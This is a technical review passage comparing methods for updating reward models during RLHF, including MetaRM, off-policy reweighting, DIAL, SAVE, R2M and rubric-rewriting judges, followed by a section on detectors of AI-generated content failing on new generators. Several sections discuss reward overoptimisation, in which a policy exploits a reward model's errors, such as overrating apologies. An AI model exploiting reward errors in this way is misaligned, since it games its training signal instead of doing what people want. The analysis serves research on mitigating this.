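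The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the effect in numbers. Let $\theta = (0.5, 0)$ and $d = (1, 0.5)$. Suppose there are two unlabelled replies ($k = 2$), and let $u = (0.2, 1)$ be the features of the first minus those of the second. Both step sizes are 1.

1. The unlabelled gap is $\theta\cdot u = 0.1$, so $J = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(0.1) = 0.262$. Its gradient is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(0.1)\sigma(-0.1)\,u = 0.125\,u$, or about $(0.025, 0.125)$.
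2. The temporary parameters are $\theta' = (0.525, 0.125)$.
3. At $\theta'$, the labelled gap is $0.525 + 0.5 \times 0.125 = 0.587$, and the pair's weight is $\sigma(-0.587) = 0.357$. Plain training would use $\theta$, where the gap is 0.5 and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$.
4. MetaRM moves the original parameters to $(0.5, 0) + 0.357 \times (1, 0.5) = (0.857, 0.179)$. Plain training moves them to $(0.878, 0.189)$.

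Fitting the labelled pair also helps widen the unlabelled gap, because $g\cdot d = 0.087$ is positive, yet MetaRM gives the pair less weight. If $d$ were $(1, -0.5)$, the two aims would conflict, and the weight would rise from 0.378 to 0.386.

The unlabelled gap itself also ends up smaller. It grows from 0.1 to 0.350 with MetaRM and to 0.364 with plain training. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. For a linear reward model, $\mathcal{L}$ is convex, and the gradient of any convex function satisfies

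$$\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta+\eta g) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big)\cdot g \ge 0$$

For any batch of labelled pairs, a small step along $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$ therefore increases $J$ by no more than a step of the same size along $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ does. This means the method widens score gaps no more than ordinary training does, although it was designed to widen them.

Because neural networks are not linear, the Hessian of a network's loss contains further terms that could reverse the effect. MetaRM may still work on large reward models, but the calculation removes the paper's explanation of why it should.

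### What the MetaRM experiments found

Dou and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 for all their models. For dialogue, they trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. For summaries, they used preference pairs based on Reddit posts. In each round, they sampled five replies per prompt from the previous round's policy (the supervised model in round one). They then trained the reward model with MetaRM on the original pairs and ran PPO.

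GPT-4 and human judges then compared the new policy's replies with the supervised model's on 100 random test prompts. The table shows how often the new policy won, first according to GPT-4 and then people. The remaining comparisons were ties or losses.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44%, 48% | 39%, 44% | 51%, 54% |
| 2 | 65%, 63% | 62%, 65% | 55%, 57% |
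| 3 | 69%, 72% | 73%, 69% | 67%, 63% |
| 4 | 64%, 68% | 67%, 65% | 78%, 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 72%, 69% |

The policies clearly improved over the first few rounds. Win rates peaked in round three for dialogue and round four for summaries, but the exact peaks are uncertain because the declines after them were only 4 to 8 percentage points. With 100 prompts per round, the margin of error on a difference between two rounds is about 13 points if the samples are independent.

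*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes training curves for the dialogue task. The reward was still rising in round four, when the win rates had fallen. This looks like mild overoptimisation, though the drop in win rates may be chance. Dou and colleagues say that the reward may be unreliable in later rounds and that GPT-4 or people still have to decide when to stop training.

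The best MetaRM rounds also did better than other training methods. These are GPT-4's verdicts:

| Compared with | Task | MetaRM won | Tied | MetaRM lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Harmlessness | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Ordinary PPO | Helpfulness | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Ordinary PPO | Summaries | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| DPO | Harmlessness | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| DPO | Helpfulness | 58% | 35% | 7% |
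| DPO | Summaries | 59% | 6% | 35% |

A further test used prompts from two datasets outside the reward model's original training data. MetaRM won 39% of the helpfulness comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 18%. On harmlessness, it won 40% and lost 26%. The rest were ties.

### What the experiments leave open

The comparison with ordinary PPO probably favored MetaRM. Dou and colleagues chose the best of four or five MetaRM rounds but don't report giving ordinary PPO more than one round. The training curves in the 2024 version show a single PPO run beside four rounds of MetaRM, and the reward curve for MetaRM's first round is nearly the same as the PPO curve. Some of MetaRM's advantage could therefore come from extra training, or from picking the best round after seeing the results.

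A fair control would set $\eta$ to zero and keep everything else the same, including the number of rounds and the method for choosing the best round. The multitask baseline in Lin and colleagues' study does this. Dou and colleagues tried three values of $\eta$, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the average win rates, as judged by GPT-4, stayed within one point of the main results. They take this as a sign of stability, but one would also expect it if the temporary step had almost no effect.

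The direct evidence about the reward model is also weak. Reward models trained with MetaRM and those trained the ordinary way were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the original data. On 1,000 prompts, the MetaRM model's score gaps on the later policy's replies were larger and more varied than the ordinary model's, most of which were below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the plot shows rescaled gaps, and if each model's gaps were rescaled separately, one extreme gap could make the rest look small.

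Even a real increase in the gaps between scores wouldn't show that the reward model ranked the new replies better, since $J$ rises just as much when the worse reply gets the higher score. Some of the improvement in win rates might come from faster learning, which a wider spread of scores allows.

A measurement of pairwise accuracy on the later policy's replies is still missing. One way to get it would be to score 1,000 labelled pairs from the round-three policy with both the MetaRM reward model and one trained at $\eta = 0$. Using the same pairs for both models would also make the comparison more precise than using a separate sample for each.

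### Other ways to meta-learn a reward

Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, judges a reward model by the policy that it produces. The method has two nested loops:

- The inner loop trains a policy on example answers from one subject area. An answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ counts in proportion to $e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, so the policy imitates high-scoring answers more closely.
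- The outer loop takes labelled preference pairs from the same area and checks whether the trained policy makes the preferred answer more probable. It then adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to improve the result, by differentiating through the policy's training.

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0. If the resulting policy ranks the rejected answers in the preference pairs above the preferred ones, the outer loop changes the scores that led to this. For a new area, developers keep the reward model fixed and train only the policy, which requires example answers from that area but no preference labels.

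Jia tested this with an 11-billion-parameter model on 22 areas that the reward model had not seen in training: 4 kinds of Amazon review and 18 Reddit subjects. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those that readers had preferred. Averaged over the subjects, the new method won 67% of the time, PPO 60%, and supervised fine-tuning alone 55%. PPO used a reward model trained on preferences from the same training areas and a policy fine-tuned on answers from the new area. The new method had the highest win rate in all 18 subjects.

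The result is broader than MetaRM's, but it concerns new subjects, not a policy that drifts during training. In the inner loop, the reward model scores only existing answers, not the policy's own, so the policy can't discover strange new replies that the reward model overrates. This avoids the usual cause of overoptimisation but doesn't show that the reward model could withstand it. The method also trains the policy differently from PPO, so its gain over PPO may not come entirely from the reward model. Jia reports accuracies of 86% for reviews and 75% for Reddit answers, but these measure how often the policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer, not how often the reward model ranks it higher.

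*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) keeps the original reward model and adds a second score from a small network trained on 64 tasks. The network's training loss includes a term that encourages widely spread scores. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt, the win rate on a standard instruction-following test rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 44.5% to 53.4%.

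Despite its name, the published algorithm has no inner update. It trains one network on the sum of the losses over all the tasks, much like the multitask baseline of Lin and colleagues. The network then stays fixed, so it can't adapt as the policy changes. The standard deviation of the scores was also lower with the extra term (0.35) than without it (0.80).

Chu also claims that the extra score leaves the best policy unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the results. Under a KL penalty, the best policy weights each reply by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so adding $\Phi$ to the reward leaves that policy unchanged only if $\Phi$ is equal for all replies to a prompt. But then $\Phi$ would have no effect in GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt. If $\Phi$ improves training, it must change the relative rewards of those replies, and whether it changes them correctly again depends on accuracy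 on the policy's own outputs.

Neither 2026 study compares against MetaRM. The closest alternative may be *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which also adapts a reward model to the current policy's unlabelled replies during PPO, but without meta-learning. It reports that the true reward improved faster than with ordinary PPO, which is a more direct test of usefulness than a wider spread of scores.

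## Adapting a reward model without new labels

MetaRM is one of several methods for updating a reward model during RLHF without labels for the policy's new replies. The others get their information from the old labels, the unlabelled replies, the reward model's own scores or a second language model. This source largely determines which errors a method can correct.

### Reweighting the old labels

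Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on its original pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. They call this off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM). With $\pi^1$ for the supervised model and $\pi^i$ for the current policy, the weight of a labelled pair is

$$w(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{\pi^i(y_c\mid x)\;\pi^i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_c\mid x)\;\pi^1(y_r\mid x)}$$

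If the current policy is three times as likely as the supervised model to write one reply and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. With these weights, the expected average loss on the old pairs equals the expected loss on pairs from the current policy. This requires no new labels, provided that people's preference between two given replies stays the same.

Reweighting can help a misspecified reward model, which cannot be right everywhere, to be right about the replies the policy now writes. But it adds no information about replies that are missing from the data. In the length example, suppose 1% of the supervised model's answers have lengths between 2 and 3, and the current policy writes only such answers. Only one old pair in 10,000 would contain two of them, and its weight would be about 10,000. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 pairs, so only about 28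 would have any weight.

With the exact weights, the reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs provably approaches the lowest achievable loss as the number of labelled pairs grows. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as many pairs.

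The exact weights worked well in the two-dimensional example. Each retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. For language models, the method runs as follows:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the supervised model, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate the weights of the same pairs under the new policy, and train a new reward model with them.
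3. Train the policy against the new reward model for another 100,000 samples. Measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of this stage instead of from the supervised model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further stage.

An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs and judged how often each policy's replies beat reference replies:

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | OCRM, three stages |
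|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and the other rows are single runs. The gains were also large when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as the judge (57.0% to 70.4%), and training took only 19% longer. OCRM evidently produces better policies, at least according to these judges, but it is much less clear that the weights are the reason.

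### How much the weights contribute

Exact weights for whole replies vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which would turn a ratio of 1,000 into 1.007. They also mix 10% of the current policy's distribution into the denominator, which limits the ratio to 10 before it is raised to that power. As a result, no pair in the main language-model experiments can have a weight above 1.0023.

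Weights can fall further than they can rise. In the chat experiments, where each reply has 106 tokens, a pair's weight is about 0.86 if the current policy is half as likely as the supervised model to choose each token in both replies. The weighting can therefore have some effect, but it is far weaker than the theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

An ablation on summaries, with one run per method, separates some of the other changes:

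| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with only the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained in three stages. The full two-stage method adds only 1.1 points to this, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviation between seeds was 2.9 points for two-stage OCRM and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM. The further 3.1 points from a third stage are more promising, but they may also come from moving the reference again or from training a fresh reward model.

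In a further set of two-stage runs without the cap on the ratio, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. An exponent of 0.03 turns a ratio of 1,000 into 1.23. All four runs beat PPO (64.4%), but the win rate showed no trend as the exponent increased. If the weights mattered much, it would probably have changed steadily as they became less flat.

The experiments don't include a control with the exponent set to zero, which would give every pair a weight of 1 and leave the rest of the method unchanged. Without this control, the experiments are better evidence for moving the KL reference than for importance weighting.

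### Learning features that old and new replies share

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* takes its extra information from unlabelled examples. The method, called DIAL, adds a second output layer, the critic, to the reward model. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train the critic to give old replies high scores and new replies low ones. A limit on how steeply its scores can change makes the gap between the averages approximate the earth mover's distance between the two sets of internal representations.
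2. Update the underlying language model to shrink that gap, while also training the reward model on the old preference labels.

If the second step succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish old replies from new ones, and the reward model has to rank both using features they share. The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the old labels and with one trained on labels from the new setting. The last row is a rank correlation, and the other rows are pairwise accuracies.

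| Old → new | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal → informal posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples → full safety dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on new labels when only the language changed. On essays, it achieved little of the improvement that new labels provide, and a simpler baseline had a slightly higher rank correlation than DIAL.

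The paper also claims to guarantee that the error on new replies is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}KD$ more than the error on old ones, where $K$ limits how fast the score can change and $D$ is the earth mover's distance between the old and new replies. Error here means the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong reply.

The length example shows that this bound needs a further condition on people's preferences. Let the reward be the length itself, so $K = 1$. Suppose every old pair has lengths 1 and 2.9, and every new pair has lengths 1 and 3.1, so $D = 0.1$. The longer answer is better in the old pairs (3.19 against 3) but worse in the new ones (2.79 against 3). The error rises from 13% to 89%, well above the bound of 18%.

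The same problem could arise in RLHF, where new replies are supposed to differ from old ones. If the new replies contain more apologies but are also clearer, removing both differences stops the reward model from overrating apologies but may also stop it from rewarding clarity. The unlabelled replies don't show which difference matters.

### How self-labelling can entrench an error

A reward model can also learn from its own pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, developers sample several replies to a prompt, treat the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train the model on the pair as usual. Like MetaRM's temporary step, this widens the gap between the replies' scores whether or not the model ranked them correctly.

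Suppose people care only about quality, but the reward is $1 \times \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$. One reply is 2 units longer than another and 0.5 units worse. It scores 0.5 points higher, so the reward model labels it as the preferred reply. A gradient step of size 1 on that label changes the reward to $0.81 \times \text{quality} + 1.26 \times \text{length}$, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 2.1. The step also reverses a correct ranking. A reply that is 1 unit better and 1 unit shorter than its rival scored 0.5 points higher before the step and scores 0.44 lower after it.

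Self-labelling can also correct errors. Suppose we start from the original reward, and one reply in the first pseudo-labelled pair is 2 units better and 0.5 units shorter than the other. The reward model labels this pair correctly, and the update changes the reward to $1.30 \times \text{quality} + 0.43 \times \text{length}$. A reply that is 0.4 units better and 1 unit shorter than another now scores 0.09 points higher, where before the update it scored 0.1 points lower.

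Pseudo-labels help if the reward model's confident rankings are mostly right and its errors are scattered. RLHF makes this less likely, because the policy learns to write replies that the reward model overrates. The reward model may then make the same error on all the highest-scoring replies, and training on the pseudo-labels will reinforce it.

Labels can be based on agreement between replies instead of on the scores. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten replies to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four replies, one of them becomes the preferred reply. In their implementation, this produced worse policies than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. The most common answer is not necessarily the best one, particularly for a summary.

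### SAVE

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to make pseudo-labels more reliable by comparing each reply with a standard for its prompt. Their method, SAVE, has four steps:

1. Sample 16 replies to each prompt from the current policy and score them.
2. Compare each score with $V(x)$, a prediction of the average score for that prompt, which comes from an extra output layer.
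3. Discard replies that score close to $V(x)$. At first, a reply must be at least 1.1 points above or below it. The limit falls to zero halfway through training.
4. Update the reward model to raise the replies above $V(x)$ and lower those below. Then refit $V(x)$ to the new average.

With one reply $y_+$ above the standard and one reply $y_-$ below it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - V(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(V(x) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

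During this update, $V(x)$ stays fixed. With more replies, the loss compares $V(x)$ with all those on each side at once.

The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks, using two different policies to generate replies:

| Training | Policy with 3 billion parameters | Policy with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
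| More training on existing preference labels | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest- against lowest-scoring reply | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE, with the actual group average in place of $V(x)$ | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE, with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE, without the changing limit | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

Letting the policy change adds only 0.3 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, and about two-thirds of the 0.8 comes from a single benchmark. With the larger policy, SAVE scored 76.8 and 76.5 under two other reinforcement learning algorithms, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the policy's drift. The drop to 69.0 is also worrying because $V(x)$ is itself a prediction of the group average, so a seemingly modest change in the standard badly damaged the reward model.

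Wang and colleagues use an example to explain why simple pseudo-labels give poor results. Asked for the topic of a passage, the policy answered "Color cinematography", which scored 7.47, and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.72. Both are correct, but the simple method would train the reward model to prefer the second. SAVE puts both answers on the same side because both scores are above $V(x)$, which is 5.38.

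This deals with false distinctions between equally good replies, but not with a bad reply that scores well above the standard. SAVE's theoretical argument has the same gap. It assumes that policy training moves towards replies on which the reward model's errors are larger, and treats these replies as informative examples. They would be informative if a person labelled them, but SAVE derives the labels from the same scores that contain the errors.

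Training with the updated reward model did produce better policies. On one set of open-ended instructions, with a language model as judge, a policy trained with the updated reward model had a win rate of 33.9%, compared with 30.2% for one trained with the original and 31.9% before any reinforcement learning.

### R2M

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adds a further source of information. As the policy processes a reply, it computes internal vectors called hidden states. The method, R2M, uses an attention layer to combine these into a single vector $\hat H$, and mixes it with the reward model's own representation $H$:

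$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H$$

The weight $\omega_t$ starts at 1 and falls to a set minimum during training, so the hidden states gradually gain influence. An output layer turns $H_{\text{final}}$ into the score. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention and output layers on

$$0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, with the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as the pseudo-labelled pair. The second is the entropy of the probabilities obtained by standardising a group's scores and applying a softmax. Standardising divides the scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the entropy unchanged. The scores 1, 2 and 3 have the same entropy, 0.74, as 10, 20 and 30. The second term can therefore change only the relative sizes of the gaps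 between scores, for example by making one reply stand out from the rest, although the paper says that lowering the entropy enlarges the gaps themselves.

The ablations measure policy win rates. The chat column is for an 8-billion-parameter policy on a standard instruction-following test:

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Further training on UltraFeedback preference pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
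| Pseudo-labels, updating only the output layer | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states, without training the new layers | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | – |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3% | – |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The fairest test of the hidden states is to compare R2M with training the reward model on pseudo-labels alone. R2M did better by 3.5 points on chat and 14.7 on summaries. Pseudo-labels alone led to worse summaries than a fixed reward model. They may have entrenched an error, although further training on labelled data from a general chat dataset did about equally badly.

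R2M's advantage was smaller when Wang and colleagues compared it with SAVE. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate from 51.7% to 52.0%, while SAVE reached 53.3%.

The R2M paper offers two answers to the entrenchment problem. The first is that the policy's hidden states add information that the scores lack. They do seem related to preferences, because replies with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than replies with different labels. But the policy learned from the reward model's scores, so its hidden states may also reflect what the reward model overrates. The second answer is that random errors cancel out when two replies are equally good. This is true of independent errors that average zero, but not of consistent errors, such as always overrating apologies.

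### What fixed benchmarks leave out

R2M's new layers initially lowered the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with the other. Training then raised it to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Both R2M and SAVE therefore improved the reward model's ranking of pairs from existing datasets.

Like other results on fixed benchmarks, these gains don't show how well the reward model ranks the drifted policy's replies. R2M's test pairs also come from the same dataset as its training prompts, which could make them easier to rank than replies to new prompts. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that researchers should test a reward model on replies generated during policy training and check whether it can distinguish between replies to the same prompt.

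A check from outside the reward model would make pseudo-labels safer. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model to score the evidence that a policy extracts from long documents, then retrains the reward model only on data filtered for consistency with the outcome. Such a filter can remove a confident mistake that leads to a wrong answer, but not one made when the answer happens to be right. It also requires tasks with checkable outcomes, which rules out most creative writing.

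### Rewriting a judge's instructions

If the reward model is a language model that follows a written scoring guide, developers can change the guide instead of the model's parameters. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, have a second language model do this during training. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization, gives the second model a sample of prompts, the policy's replies, their scores and the current guide. Every ten batches, it revises the guide in three steps:

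1. It checks whether the scores are accurate and whether the policy is exploiting a loophole.
2. It adds or clarifies criteria, with examples, and adjusts the scoring ranges. This produces one proposed revision for each sampled reply.
3. It merges the proposals into a single guide, which the judge uses from then on.

If the policy starts to put an apology in every reply, for example, the second model could add a criterion that penalises unnecessary apologies. A fixed guide written before training might not cover this.

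The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on about 26,000 essay prompts, with 40 revisions to the judge's guide during training. The judge and the model that revised the guide each had 32 or 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the final essays. The policies trained with changing guides did better than those trained with fixed ones, including a guide written by experts. The best results came from using the 72-billion-parameter model in both roles.

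Kim and colleagues point out that rising rewards during these runs are not evidence of improvement, because each revision can add criteria and raise the maximum score. They also train on the raw scores, so some of the gain might come from a wider spread of scores rather than a better ranking.

The new information comes from applying the second model's general knowledge to the policy's current replies. This can correct a vague or incomplete guide. It is less likely to correct a preference that both models share, and in the best-performing setup the same model fills both roles.

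*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a model to write criteria for each question and keeps the judge frozen. The criteria receive a reward of 1 if the judge ranks a pair of replies correctly when using them, and 0 otherwise. The pairs come entirely from the policy's own output, with no human annotation, so the method depends on how reliably it can identify the better reply.

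### Ensembles and weight averaging

Another approach is to rely less on scores that are likely to be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models and penalised replies on which they disagreed. One way is to use the lowest score. Another is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$\bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

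Suppose three reward models give one reply scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another reply 5, 1 and 0. Both replies average 2. Subtracting the variance times $\lambda = 0.1$ leaves the first at about 2.0 but lowers the second to about 1.5. If all three models overrate apologies by 3 points, though, the shared error adds no penalty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because the members shared some errors.

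*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one model. This is the same as averaging their scores if the models are linear, and approximates it for neural networks. Scoring a reply then takes no more compute than with one reward model, but it produces only one score, so disagreement between the models can no longer be measured.

Ackermann and colleagues note that these methods do not directly address the shift in the policy's replies, and could be combined with one that does. Later experiments by Wolf and colleagues partly did this by combining reward models from successive rounds of retraining, which helped mainly with the larger reward models. However, each new member of those ensembles was trained on fresh labels, an advantage that the other methods in this section lack.

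## Detectors of AI-generated content when new generators appear

A detector of AI-generated content estimates whether AI generated a text, image or recording. Labelled examples from a new generator are easy to get, but detectors still often fail on new generators, and a careless update can greatly reduce their accuracy on older ones.

### What detectors learn from

Many image generators build a small internal picture and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. *Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how early detectors looked for this pattern in an image's frequencies or in the relations between neighbouring pixels. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, leave other traces, and researchers began to check how closely such a model could reconstruct an image. Many recent detectors instead classify images using features from large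 pretrained vision models.

Some text detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. Others, such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Music detectors learn from spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, or from features that a pretrained audio model extracts from the audio.

These traces depend on how a generator works, so a generator with a different design may not leave them. Suppose a detector flags any image with trace A, which appears in 98% of an old generator's images and 1% of photographs. If a new generator leaves a different trace, and A appears in only 1% of its images, the detector will miss the other 99%. It will still be right about 99% of photographs, so testing it on real images would not reveal the problem. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated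 Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing earlier work, that detectors tend to treat images without the familiar traces as real.

Generators with related designs do share traces. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) trained music detectors on eleven generators and tested them on a twelfth, holding out each of the twelve in turn. Detection generally worked best when the training set included another generator of the same architecture family. The exceptions were two versions of DiffRhythm, which share a family, but one generates a song whole and the other generates it in blocks.

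A detector may also learn to rely on features unrelated to how the music was made, such as clip length. Five of the twelve generators produced only 10-second clips, while the human tracks were longer. When Du and colleagues cut human tracks to 10 seconds and padded them with silence, SpecTTTra, a standard detector, labelled all of them as machine-made, compared with 0.5% of the same tracks unaltered. Du and colleagues therefore gave every detector the same 5-second window in their main tests.

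### How much accuracy detectors lose

The *Fleet* study tested five fixed image detectors on 64 generators. Their accuracy was 96.0% to 99.8% on validation images from the older training distribution, but only 71% to 77% on the generated images in the new benchmark. On images from one recent commercial model, Nano Banana Pro, accuracy fell as low as 0.12%.

Some of this kind of loss comes from a badly placed threshold. Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, tested a detector called SPAI on images from 19 recent generators. Its AUROC was 0.90, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 64.7%. After an update, its AUROC rose to 0.96 and its accuracy to 89.1%.

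If half the images are generated, and the scores of real and generated images are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.90 allows about 82% accuracy at the best threshold. Under these rough assumptions, about 17 of the 24 points gained came from the scores moving relative to the threshold, and about 7 from better ranking. An operator with labelled images from the new generators could have gained the 17 points by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the detector.

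In other cases, detectors fail even to rank machine text above human text. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports results for text detectors on successive versions of the same language models. Across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an average AUROC of 0.31, so it usually ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text. Its AUROC also changed by as much as 0.55 between versions. Another detector, Binoculars, had an average AUROC of 0.80, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.08.

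The choice of detector can matter more than the generator. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Alshammari and Rao, 2025) tested six public tools in March 2025 on 49 unaltered answers from DeepSeek-V3, then a new model. Three tools gave the answers average AI scores of 98% to 100%, while two others averaged 3% and 8%. The sample is small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

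At a false-positive rate of 5%, the music detector SpecTTTra caught about 95% of tracks from generators in its training set and 40% from the generator left out of training. It caught 4.5% of tracks from the first DiffRhythm model, no better than flagging 5% of all music at random.

### Newer does not always mean harder

Studies disagree on whether newer generators are harder to detect. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites research in which detectors flagged text from older and smaller models more easily. In *LLMTrace* (2025), Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues trained two detectors to locate machine-written passages in mixed texts, and one did better on newer generators. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 for each year later that a generator came out. The other detector showed a smaller trend that was not statistically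 significant.

Tolstykh and colleagues caution against attributing this result to the generators being newer. The oldest generators in their test were small open models that were rare in the training data, while the newer commercial models were common, so the test can't separate the effect of release date from that of training coverage. A fair test would compare generators from different years that have the same size and openness and similar training coverage.

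Their detectors also did worse on an outside benchmark made up mostly of text from GPT-2 and other old models than on a version built with ChatGPT. So a detector trained on text from current models can have trouble with text from obsolete ones, and operators may cause this problem when they stop using their old training data.

File formats can also produce a false trend. In tests by Wang, Lan and colleagues, an image detector called NPR had an average precision of 42% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, and 94% on FLUX.1, from 2024. The Stable Diffusion images were JPEG files, whose compression removes fine pixel patterns, while the FLUX.1 images were PNG files, which preserve them.

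Training on texts from many generators may reduce the accuracy a detector loses on generators it has never seen. Tolstykh and colleagues used texts from 38 language models, left all of one provider's models out of training, and tested the detector on one of them. Leaving them out changed the F1 score for machine text from 0.839 to 0.828 for DeepSeek, from 0.811 to 0.809 for Mistral and from 0.872 to 0.877 for Llama. These results are encouraging, but the remaining training models were from the same period and had similar prompts, so next year's models might be harder to detect.

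### Why plain fine-tuning causes forgetting

Fine-tuning a detector on examples from a new generator can raise its accuracy on that generator but lower it on older ones. In *LiteUpdate*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned NPR, a detector they had first trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1, on images from DALL-E 3. Its accuracy on DALL-E 3 rose from 57.6% to 81.4%, but its accuracy on the Stable Diffusion 2.1 test set fell from 91.4% to 71.2%. The average of the two rose by less than 2 percentage points.

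Losses in accuracy can build up over many updates. Wang, Lan and colleagues updated a detector 13 times, once for each new generator that it handled poorly. With plain fine-tuning, its final average accuracy over all 14 generators was 73.9%. Retraining from scratch on all the data at every step gave 96.0%, but the amount of training required grows with each release.

They explain forgetting with a second-order approximation. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the detector's parameters and $H$ the Hessian of the old loss, which measures its curvature. If the old parameters were at a minimum, the old loss rises by about

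$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta$$

A change of 1 in a direction with curvature 10 adds 5 to the loss on the old generators' content, while the same change in a direction with curvature 0.1 adds 0.05. Fine-tuning on new data ignores this difference, so it may move the parameters a long way in a high-curvature direction. Smaller or partial updates can help a lot because halving the movement cuts the added loss to a quarter.

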